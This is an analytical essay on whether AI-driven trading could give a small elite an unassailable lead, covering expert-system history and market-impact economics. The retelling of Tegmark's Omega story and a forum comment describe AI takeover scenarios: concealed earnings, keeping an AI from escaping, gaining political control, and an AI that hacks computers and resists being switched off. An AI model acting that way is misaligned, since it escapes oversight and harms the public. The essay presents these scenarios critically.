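# Can a technological elite use advanced AI and automated trading to gain a permanent lead over everyone else?

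## The argument, its origins and the terms it uses

Writers on technology have argued since at least the 1990s that advanced artificial intelligence could give lasting power to very few people. In one version of the argument, whoever controls the best AI can use it to make money, mainly by trading in financial markets, then spend the profit on better AI and repeat the cycle until nobody else can catch up. The technological elite in this argument is the small group that owns, operates or has first use of the most capable AI systems and the computers they run on. Its members might be the founders of an AI company, the partners in a trading firm, or a few officials with privileged access.

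The elite would gain an unassailable lead, meaning an advantage that rivals could not close by any means open to them, even acting together. The lead would have to survive even if rivals copied the technology, hired away the people who built it and pooled their budgets, and governments imposed taxes, regulation or confiscation.

### Five links

The argument is a chain, and any of its links can break while the rest hold:

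1. Lead: a small group gets better AI than anyone else has.
2. Profit: the group turns its better AI into money.
3. Compounding: the money buys still better AI, which earns more money, and the lead widens.
4. Personal control: identifiable people decide what happens with the result.
5. Exclusion: everyone else fails to catch up, for good.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. As an illustration, if each of the five steps has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole argument has about a 17% chance. These chances may rise or fall together, though, since a group that starts with an enormous lead would presumably find it easier both to make money and to keep others out.

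Today, a lead in AI would mean having the best frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running these models takes compute, or processing capacity, which in practice comes from large data centres full of specialised chips. Money matters to the argument largely because it can buy compute.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights private and charge for access to the model. Others publish them, making it an open-weight model, which anyone with enough compute can download and run. Keeping a leading model private withholds little from rivals who can download one nearly as good.

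Trading looks like the most direct way to turn intelligence into money, since it requires no product and no customers in the ordinary sense. A trader's edge, or alpha, is the return the trader expects above the market return for the same risk. If shares of a certain riskiness return 8% a year and a fund expects 11% from equally risky holdings, its edge is three percentage points. Some trading firms, such as market makers, depend much less on picking winners. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell, say at $10.00 and $10.01, and earns the difference. Better AI might help the fund forecast and the market maker adjust its prices.

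The largest of the other routes to profit is supplying AI that does people's work, which has little to do with financial markets. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts world spending on human labour at roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world output. If AI came to surpass people at the vast majority of tasks, a similar share might go to whoever supplied the AI.

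### Rich, dominant, unassailable

Arguments about AI and power often fail to distinguish three very different conditions. The mildest is being rich. 80,000 Hours puts the combined wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion. They can buy companies and political influence, but other people can still outbid, tax or overtake them.

Dominating one industry is a stronger position, but it still leaves a firm dependent on other industries. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that chips from the American designer Nvidia made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Yet Nvidia relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips, and both companies' governments can restrict whom they sell to.

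There is no clear historical example of an unassailable lead. The nearest may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration as a process in which AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the outcome becomes an order "that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The last part of this definition is close to an unassailable lead, which does not require the other two. A group could hold such a lead and leave everyone else prosperous and free, though everyone else would have to trust the group to keep doing so.

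Power today is far less concentrated than this. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. The company with the largest revenue in their figures, Walmart, takes in $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion GDP. Even that overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds.

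80,000 Hours also considers what it would take for one country or company to "outgrow the world", meaning to outpace everyone else's growth until it has nearly all resources. Such an actor would have to start with more than half of world GDP, forgo some gains from trade, keep its technology from leaking, and be willing to set an example that factions inside it might later follow. The largest economy would first have to double its share of world GDP, while a company of Walmart's size would have to increase its share about eightyfold.

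### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "tiny elite" entered this debate through Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. He used it in the manifesto that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published under duress in 1995. Bill Joy (2000) quoted the passage containing the phrase at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

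Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. Either the machines then make their own decisions or people keep control of them. If people keep control, he wrote, the average man may run his own car and computer, but the large systems will be "in the hands of a tiny elite". He thought this was already true in his own time, but that better techniques would give the elite more control and the masses would become superfluous because nobody would need their work. The elite might then exterminate them, use propaganda to reduce their numbers, or look after them like domestic animals. Kaczynski described the elite's control of the machines but assumed, without explaining how, that it would get ahead, pay for them and keep them from anyone else.

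Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted to seeing some merit in the reasoning. Joy's own main fear, and the subject of most of the essay, was instead that technology would spread too easily. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, because these technologies require knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities.

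The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual technical term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether a single AI project would reach that level and use it to form a "singleton", one global decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of coordination. The answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, which ran from a few months to a few years in the historical cases he looked at. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it quickly enough, even a gap like that might be enough, because the second project could already be accelerating and still be far behind when the first got there. Bostrom also distinguished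 the group that builds a system from the group that controls it, since a few people might control a system that thousands built.

*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage is relative to its time. A technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. The entry also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a dominant party may have to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Bostrom's term overlaps with the idea of an unassailable lead, but the two differ. An advantage big enough for world domination could disappear if its holder waited too long to use it, and people with no wish to rule might hold a lead that nobody can close.

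Readers discussing Grace's summary brought up trading. One of them imagined a hedge fund that sets out to dominate the world and secretly develops a self-improving AI skilled at trading, breaking into computers and reading business documents. The commenter expected the plan to fail early, because other traders would notice the fund's advantage at once and investigators would follow, before the AI had learned how to influence politicians or stop people switching it off. This is only an online comment, but it identifies a problem with using trading to gain power. The winnings come from other traders, who have every reason to look into them.

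The fullest version of the argument is a fictional story in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Nautilus published an excerpt as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds Prometheus, an AI that is good at one thing, programming other AI systems. They launch it on a Friday morning, and by nightfall it has redesigned itself enough times to start earning money.

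The team earns its first money from piecework rather than trading. It uses Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Prometheus writes software for about half of the job categories, and the team runs it on rented computers under thousands of invented names. Each dollar spent on computing brings in more than two dollars of wages, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. At that rate the team soon runs out of jobs to do, and it finds it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

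The Omegas then consider making "a killing on the stock market" but drop the idea, because new rules on derivatives, brought in after a crash, limit what they can do, and because even returns far above other investors' would fall well short of what they could earn by selling their own products. They reject computer games, which might give Prometheus a way to escape, and settle on animated films and series. The media company takes in $10 million a day within a month of its launch and over $100 million a day after three months. Over the next few years, the Omegas get better hardware, set up a network of disguised technology companies, launch news channels and finally gain political control. Trading comes up again only late in the story, when they are already close to running the planet. Investment firms around the world then notice that their algorithms have stopped working and that someone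 always seems to outsmart them.

Tegmark's story therefore supports the trading version less than one might expect. The group becomes dominant through its products, and superior trading is something it could do once dominant. Tegmark also assumes two other links in the argument, that the team stays loyal to its chief executive and his plan throughout, and that rivals fail to respond, mostly because they do not know who their opponent is.

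Two years later, Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, offered a similar idea in place of a business plan. Brian Merchant recounts in a report for the AI Now Institute (2024) that the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman at a public event in the spring of 2019 how the company meant to earn revenue. Altman replied that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, though Merchant takes Altman to have been serious. OpenAI had by then set up a for-profit arm, and Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised* (2019) reported that it capped the first investors' profits at 100 times what they put in. Such a high cap suggests that OpenAI had at least considered the possibility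 of reaching it. However, Altman did not name a market or a method, and trading is only one of the ways such a system might try to generate a return.

### What the critics reply

One reply is that power belongs to organisations, and individuals hold it only while others cooperate. The head of an AI company controls its models because engineers, directors, investors, suppliers and a government go along with it. Stead and Hobbs, who take the danger of concentration seriously, accept that this has been true in the past. Heads of state have needed officers and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and executives. Large undertakings also need more people, each of whom can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. When a board dismisses a chief executive, the company keeps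 the models, chips and bank accounts. On this reasoning, any permanent lead would belong to a firm or a state, and the people in charge of it would change. Proponents answer that AI could replace the people whose cooperation leaders have needed, even the soldiers in a coup.

Critics also argue from the record of earlier technologies. People expected great things of expert systems, the 1980s programs that applied specialists' knowledge as written rules, and later of automated trading. Both could beat humans at particular tasks, and some owners did very well from them, but the critics say neither gave anyone dominance outside the task itself. One reason to expect this pattern to continue is that a new system competes against people who also have machines. When another reader of Grace's summary predicted that an AI would improve its high-frequency trading strategies faster than a human could,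 someone replied that the realistic opponent was a human working with a narrower AI. Anyone who thinks the next system will be different needs to explain which of its abilities would carry an advantage from one field into all the others.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holders to others, is an objection to the last step of the argument. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised it in a guest section of Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually reach the whole world, or in wartime a country or coalition. A small group that is ahead will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to outweigh its size. The group will also normally sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something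 like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion he added that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

His figure depends on where the team starts. Ten thousand times $1 billion is $10 trillion, but an organisation already spending on the scale of Walmart's revenue would need only a fifteenfold increase to reach that sum. One reader objected that a project would not need half the world economy, only the part that mattered, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that it might steal what it could not earn. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with robbing them.

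He allowed an exception. If the relative value of resources changed abruptly, so that capacity for AI research went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and that it would happen only if the change also took the world by surprise.

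## Expert systems in the 1980s: an earlier forecast of dominance

The expert systems that critics cite as a precedent each covered a single field, such as diagnosing infections or interpreting measurements from an oil well. The builders interviewed specialists and recorded their knowledge as if-then rules, which formed the program's knowledge base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied these rules to the facts of each case to draw conclusions.

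Suppose a computer manufacturer has a program with three rules for checking orders. They are invented and much simpler than real ones:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If the order includes a controller and the main cabinet has no free slot for it, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet but no cable to connect it, add the cable.

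A customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose main cabinet is already full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. Rule 2 then applies because the main cabinet has no room for the controller, so the program adds a second cabinet. Rule 3 applies once that cabinet has been added. The finished order contains three parts the customer did not ask for, and the program can show which rule added each. Nobody had to plan this sequence. Working from facts to conclusions is called forward chaining. Other expert systems used backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion, such as a diagnosis, and looks for facts that would support it.

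### The forecast and the Fifth Generation project

The best-known forecast of dominance came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whose group had pioneered expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. In *The fifth generation* (1984), a magazine version of their 1983 book, they predicted that machines built around knowledge would turn a small advantage into a large one and eventually a decisive one in any kind of competition, including those over personal power, national economies and war. Today's argument relies on a similar claim that an early lead compounds.

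Feigenbaum and McCorduck were writing about Japan, whose government had announced a ten-year project in October 1981 to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that would hold conversations, understand speech and pictures, learn, and draw inferences. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to match or perhaps double that sum. ICOT, the institute in charge, opened in Tokyo in April 1982 with researchers on loan from eight companies and two national laboratories. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August, they found forty people at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and some terminals.

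They nevertheless thought that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. They also expected Japanese manufacturers to use the machines to design better goods of every other kind. By the mid-1990s, they suggested, Japan might have an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world". *Computers that think in Japanese?* (1984), a newspaper review of the book, similarly suggested that success could easily make Japan the dominant industrial power.

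But Feigenbaum and McCorduck also wrote that the new knowledge would be for sale, and within reach of anybody who wanted it. The two predictions seem hard to reconcile. Competitors who bought the machines could also design better goods, leaving Japan with only the profit from selling the machines and any head start from using them first.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was doubtful for other reasons. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he expected ICOT to succeed in building computers with many processors working in parallel, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he thought giving machines common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on the problem, he was told that no one was. He also disliked the talk of a battle to the death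 that only one country's computer industry could survive.

McCarthy was largely right. ICOT built its parallel computers, but the project was a commercial failure, and in 1992 the Japanese trade ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project's announcement had alarmed other governments into funding programmes of their own. The United States spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and Britain ran a smaller programme from 1984 to 1990.

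### XCON, a system that worked

XCON, an expert system at the Massachusetts computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), is a more informative case than the Fifth Generation project because it worked. The Fifth Generation project mostly shows what happens when a technology fails to arrive.

DEC let customers choose the components of its VAX computers individually. A typical system had about 90 components, and orders often left out something essential or combined parts that would not work together. The company had tried and failed several times to automate the checking with conventional software. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built a rule-based program, at first called R1, that filled gaps in each order and drew diagrams showing how the parts fitted together. He described its development in *The Formative Years* (1981).

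McDermott's prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and he noted with some surprise that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six specialists then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980.

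XCON worked less smoothly in regular use. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which were order-entry errors and misunderstandings by the person filing the report. The other three, faults in the program's rules or parts data, therefore affected roughly 24% of orders, at a time when people at DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90% right. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with an improved accuracy of 95–98%, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University.

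Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the savings as $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text reports that DEC claimed about $40 million, and that the system cost many millions to build. These were good results for one program, but even the higher figure was only about 0.5% of DEC's 1986 revenue of about $7.6 billion.

Keeping XCON up to date was expensive. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed every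 year. If the changes fell evenly across 2,500 rules, DEC's staff would have had to revise four or five rules every working day.

DEC was the world's second-largest computer company in the late 1980s. It then lost customers to personal computers and cheaper workstations, made heavy losses in the early 1990s, and in 1998 sold itself to Compaq, a maker of personal computers, for about $9.6 billion. XCON could make sure that VAX computers shipped with the right cables, but it had no bearing on demand for them.

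### The collapse of the Lisp machine

Some companies tried to profit from expert systems by selling the hardware. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Xerox, Texas Instruments and two companies founded by people from MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold workstations designed to run Lisp quickly, each of which could cost as much as a house.

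The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp well at a much lower price, and personal computers were catching up. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993.

Many users also found that they could do without Lisp. When XCON's underlying software was in Lisp, the program took about 15 minutes of processor time per order on a VAX. McDermott expected a version in BLISS, a conventional programming language, to take about a minute and a half. The telephone company AT&T made a similar change with its own configuration program, PROSE. Wright and colleagues built the prototype with Lisp software but based the working system on software in C, which could run on any computer with the Unix operating system. By 1989 the best-selling expert-system software for personal computers ran on MS-DOS,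 the standard operating system for office PCs.

### Why no user became dominant

In 2018, veterans of the expert systems industry met to discuss why it had declined. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of their session, lists topics including capturing expertise, scalability, customer support and the lack of standards. Most of these concern the companies that sold the systems. The argument about a technological elite is more about the users, some of whom, such as DEC, had systems that worked.

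Part of the explanation is that expert systems were brittle. They could do well on the cases their rules covered and then fail on a slightly different one, because they had no general understanding to fall back on. For the same reason, success in one field did little to help in the next. DEC went on to build systems for advising sales staff, preparing customers' sites and designing chips, but each needed its own rules. The people who maintained XCON had no time to work on the sales program, so DEC had to train others and eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

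Getting the knowledge out of specialists was also slow. They could not just recite what they knew, and much of it emerged only when they saw the program make a mistake. DEC's specialists swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant about two parts of the task, but they had not. Wright and colleagues found the same bottleneck at AT&T. An expert system's abilities therefore did not compound in the way the argument requires, because each addition took more of the specialists' time and a bigger system needed more people to maintain it.

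Even when XCON gave the right answer, its value depended on how the rest of the business used it. DEC had wanted the program largely to add missing parts to orders, about a fifth of which were incomplete. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that these additions made the program less useful. The factory assembled what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included the added parts was no help in putting the machine together. McDermott and two colleagues changed the program to configure such orders both with and without the additions. The change took less than a month's work, but nobody had thought to mention the problem earlier.

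DEC could not have kept the technique to itself anyway. The Pentagon's research agency had funded the research behind the language McDermott used to write XCON's rules, and he described the program's design in a magazine anyone could read. AT&T learned from XCON's difficulties and stored the product knowledge for its own system, PROSE, in a form that was easier to keep consistent. PROSE could send a valid order to the factory at the push of a button, while preparing one by hand had generally taken one to two weeks. Cheap general-purpose computers then let small firms use the basic method.

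The spread of the technique probably mattered less than it might seem. Even if DEC had kept XCON secret and exclusive, it would have had only a better way of configuring DEC computers. The task was so narrow that it limited what DEC could earn from the system, however good it became.

### How far the analogy goes

This history alone should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that advanced AI will bring dominance. Suppose someone puts that chance at 20%. The probability that narrow systems like XCON would have brought nobody dominance might be 95% if general AI will bring it, and 99% if general AI will not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives 0.20 × 0.95 ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99), or about 19%. The inputs are made up, but any reasonable ones give a similar result, because a narrow technology would probably fail to bring dominance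 whether or not general AI will.

The history is stronger evidence about how reliable forecasters are. Feigenbaum knew expert systems as well as anyone, but he badly misjudged what they would do for Japan within about a decade. Other technical experts were less confident. McCarthy doubted the timetable from the start, and Polit was warning companies against inflated expectations while XCON was still growing.

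The reasons for the failure apply to current AI to different degrees. The difficulty of acquiring knowledge has changed the most. McDermott blamed the tangled state of his early rules partly on the field's "current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Current models learn from vast amounts of text and other data without anyone writing rules, and the same model can write software, translate and summarise a contract, so not every new field will need its own team of interviewers. But some knowledge has never been recorded, such as how DEC's factories dealt with incomplete orders, and a model has to get it from the people who know it or from watching them work.

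Brittleness is a weaker objection now, because current models can often handle cases that nobody foresaw. They still make mistakes, and these are in one respect harder to fix, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that no person wrote. DEC's staff could trace a bad configuration to a particular rule and rewrite it.

Hardware is a bigger barrier to competing in AI now than it was in the 1980s, when a cheap computer could soon run the same expert system as an expensive one. Very few organisations can afford the data centres needed to train a frontier model, even if open-weight models let many others use something nearly as good.

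A company with the best AI still needs chips, electricity, customers and government permission, much as DEC needed people to keep buying minicomputers. How long these needs constrain it depends on how much of the other work AI can take over. XCON did one step in making a computer, and DEC's staff did the rest. The owner of a system that could also design the computer, sell it and run the factory would need far fewer people's cooperation, but would still have to own the factory or pay someone who did.

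## How a better forecast becomes trading profit, and what limits it

Unlike XCON, a trading system can work in any market where prices move. Its profits are limited because its owner has to win money from other traders, many of whom are looking for the same opportunities, and because each purchase pushes up the price of the next one.

### From forecast to order

Suppose a share trades at $100 and a fund's AI expects it to be worth $100.50 tomorrow. The rest of the market expects no change, so the fund has an edge of 0.5%. If everyone had expected $100.50, the share would already trade at about that price, and an equally accurate forecast would earn the fund nothing.

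An edge raises the fund's average return, but many individual trades still lose money. If the share typically moves 2% a day and its expected gain is 0.5%, it will still fall on about two days in five. The fund needs many such forecasts before its results depend more on skill than on luck.

To act on the forecast, the fund has to find sellers. On most exchanges, people who want to sell post offers, such as 500 shares at $100.01 and 800 at $100.02. If the fund tried to buy 280,000 shares at once, it would use up the cheapest offers and pay more and more for the rest, so it splits the purchase into many small orders and sends them over several hours. Researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder and the pieces child orders. New sellers turn up while the fund is buying, but the price still rises, partly because other traders notice the demand and suspect that the buyer knows something they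 don't.

By the time the fund finishes buying, it might have paid an average of $100.33 a share. The extra 33 cents is the cost of market impact, which is the price movement caused by a trader's own buying or selling. If the forecast is right, the fund gains 17 cents a share instead of 50, but if the price goes back to $100, it loses 33 cents a share.

### Who pays for the winnings

In this example, the fund's 17 cents comes from the people who sold too cheaply. The economist William Sharpe applied the same reasoning to the whole market in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991). He divided investors into passive ones, who hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active ones, who hold anything else. Passive investors earn the market return by definition. The two groups together own the whole market, so active investors as a group must also earn the market return before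 costs. Active managers have higher costs, so their clients earn less on average than passive investors.

Suppose a $100 billion market returns 8% in a year. Passive investors hold $40 billion of it and earn 8%, so the active investors who hold the other $60 billion must also earn 8% on average. If a group with superior AI invests $6 billion of that active money and earns 18%, it makes $600 million more than it would have at the market return. The remaining $54 billion of active money then earns about 6.9%, which is $600 million less than it would have earned at 8%.

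Anyone who keeps losing to better-informed traders can switch to an index fund, which holds the whole market and doesn't rely on forecasts. The more people do this, the less the elite can win from trading.

Even passive investors have to trade regularly, because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change which companies they include. Pedersen's *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) objected that Sharpe's equality holds only if the market portfolio never changes. Active managers can profit from passive investors' trades, and Pedersen concluded that active managers as a group can be worth paying for because they help direct capital to where it is useful. *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025), a blog post from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment managers, also argues that active management is not zero-sum.

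Pedersen's correction adds to the list of people an elite could profit from. Some of them may not mind: a pension fund that needs cash today may happily accept a slightly low price. Still, every trade needs someone on the other side. Trading differs in this way from selling films or software, as Tegmark's Omegas did, where revenue can grow because customers are getting something they want.

### Why an edge survives, and why it shrinks

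*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why anyone should profit from better information. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, research would earn nothing and nobody would pay for it, so prices could not reflect what it would have found. In the paper's model, the market settles at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, and these traders earn enough from the rest to cover the cost of their research.

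Imagine that satellite data on harvests costs $1 million a year, and that each of the three traders who buy it earns $3 million in revenue from it. Other traders will start buying it too. Their orders will move prices sooner, and each trader's revenue will fall towards $1 million. If AI then cuts the cost of the same analysis to $10,000, even more traders will do it and revenue per trader will fall again. Cheap AI should therefore remove most of the profit from any research that everyone can do.

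This depends on other traders being able to get the same information at a similar price. A group whose AI nobody else could rent or imitate would not face that competition. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, it might earn far more than its costs, but only for as long as it could keep others out.

Extra money can also shrink the return from an edge, even when only one manager has it. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models investors who add money to a fund after good results. The manager has trouble investing the extra money as profitably, and investors stop adding more once they no longer expect the fund to beat an index fund after fees.

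For example, a manager might find $20 million of gains above the market each year, regardless of the fund's size. The fund charges an annual fee of 1%. When the fund has $500 million, the gains equal 4% of its assets, so investors beat the market by three percentage points after the fee. More investors join until the fund reaches $2 billion, when the gains equal 1% and just cover the fee. Investors now get the market return, while the manager collects $20 million a year. Someone looking only at the fund's returns after fees would see no skill, although the manager is as skilled as before.

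Berk and Green's working paper (2002) fitted the model to data on fund flows and survival rates, and found them consistent with 80% of active managers having at least enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles what happens when investment returns move a fund away from its best size, which is a reason for some caution about the 80% figure.

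A technological elite trading with its own money could avoid this problem by turning investors away. But it would face the same problem when it reinvested its profits, because large orders cost more per dollar traded than small ones.

### The square-root law of market impact

How much more it costs follows a surprisingly simple rule, called the square-root law:

cost per dollar traded = Y × s × √(Q/V)

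Q is the order's size in dollars, and V is the value of all trading in the share on a normal day. The share's daily volatility, s, is the typical size of its daily price movement. Y is a constant, usually about 1.

With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's trading costs 0.2% of its value. An order four times as big costs 0.4% of its value, so the total cost is eight times as high. According to the formula, spreading the order over more days does not reduce the cost. Over four days, a share's typical movement doubles and its trading volume quadruples, and the two effects cancel.

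Under the square-root law, an order 100 times as big costs ten times as much per dollar traded. Large traders would pay more under traditional economic models, which assumed that impact grows in direct proportion to the order, so the same order would cost 100 times as much per dollar.

One explanation for the square-root law is that few people will sell near the current price and more will sell further from it. If the total on offer grows with the square of the distance from the current price, then the distance a buyer pushes the price grows with the square root of the order size. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) points out that this ignores orders that appear only after the buying has started. In its experiments, which removed one feature of trading at a time, the law broke down only without order splitting or without new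 offers to replace the used ones. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that there is still no consensus on the cause.

The evidence for the pattern itself is much better. Earlier studies estimated the exponent at between 0.4 and 0.7, where 0.5 is an exact square root. They covered American and European shares, futures, options and bitcoin, but many of them each used the private records of a single hedge fund or bank. The largest test so far is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), by Sato and Kanazawa, two physicists at Kyoto University. The company that runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange gave them a complete record of orders from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers that let them follow individual trading desks.

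Sato and Kanazawa treated consecutive orders from the same desk, in the same direction and on the same day, as one large order. They kept the large orders that took more than a minute and measured how far the price moved from the beginning to the end of each. Because the exchange reassigned its identifiers in 2015, they treated each stock before and after the change as separate cases, which gave them 2,299 cases with at least 100,000 large orders each.

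The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The same analysis of a simulated market, where the exponent was exactly 0.5, also gave an average of 0.489. The method therefore slightly underestimates the exponent, and the corrected average is 0.500. The spread in the simulation was nearly as wide as the real one, so most of the variation between shares seems to be noise.

The results for individual traders are more relevant to an elite with better AI. Across 1,293 active traders, the average exponent was 0.493, and chance alone would again produce most of the spread. These traders presumably differed a good deal in skill and strategy, yet the data are consistent with the same square-root relationship for all of them. Better software may reduce the constant Y, but nothing in the Tokyo data suggests it can change the exponent.

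The study has two limitations. A run of orders in one direction may not come from a single decision. Sato and Kanazawa also excluded days when the exchange's limits on price movements were triggered, because important news usually causes this. Those are among the days a good forecaster would most want to predict.

The value of Y is less certain than the square root. In Tokyo it averaged 0.842 for the full price movement, but Sato and Kanazawa measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. For a price that moves at random, this gap is about 1.6 times the standard deviation, which is the usual measure, so Y would be roughly 1.3 by that measure. The average cost is lower than the full movement because the trader buys the first shares before the price has risen much. According to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026), the price follows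 a square root during the order as well as at its end, so the average cost is two-thirds of the full movement and the Y for average cost is about 0.9.

The constant may be lower for the most heavily traded shares. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, analysed 178 days of trading in Apple and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. He put the constant for the full movement at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. He had no trader identifiers, so he had to guess which orders belonged together.

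The fund cannot avoid these costs by selling at the price it has just pushed up, because part of the rise usually disappears after the buying ends. Some of it may last longer. *Markets never forget*, a column in the trade publication Risk, describes recent research that finds persistent effects on prices. According to the column, other traders can profit from this impact.

### The most profitable order

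The law makes it possible to work out how much a forecast is worth. A fund with an edge a that trades Q dollars expects to gain aQ before costs. Its total cost is Q times the cost per dollar, so its expected profit is:

profit = aQ − Y s Q^1.5 / √V

The first term grows in proportion to the order and the second grows faster, so profit rises, reaches a maximum and then falls. At the maximum, one more dollar of trading adds as much cost as gain:

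a = 1.5 × Y s √(Q/V)

Solving for Q gives the best size:

Q* = V × (2a / 3Ys)²

At this size the cost per dollar is two-thirds of the edge, whatever the other numbers are. The fund keeps the remaining third, so its maximum profit is aQ*/3, or:

maximum profit = (4/27) × a³V / (Y²s²)

For the share with a 0.5% edge and 2% volatility, if V is $1 billion and Y is 1, the best order is about $27.8 million, or roughly 278,000 shares at $100, and it earns about $46,000.

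| Order | Gain before costs | Cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5,000 | $600 | $4,400 |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| $27.8 million | $139,000 | $93,000 | $46,000 |
| $40 million | $200,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| $62.5 million | $312,500 | $312,500 | $0 |
| $100 million | $500,000 | $632,000 | −$132,000 |

At the most profitable order size, the fund pays $100.33 per share on average, as in the earlier example. If the price rises with the square root of the number of shares bought, the last share costs $100.50, which is what the fund thinks it is worth. The fund therefore buys until the price matches its forecast, and all its profit comes from the shares it bought earlier at lower prices.

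A fund that started with $1 million and got this opportunity every day could grow to about $2.8 million in a year of 250 trading days. But once the fund can put $27.8 million into the share, it has reached the strategy's capacity, and additional money does not help. The fund then makes $46,000 a day whether its owner has $50 million or $50 billion. Borrowing would let the fund reach this capacity sooner but would not raise it.

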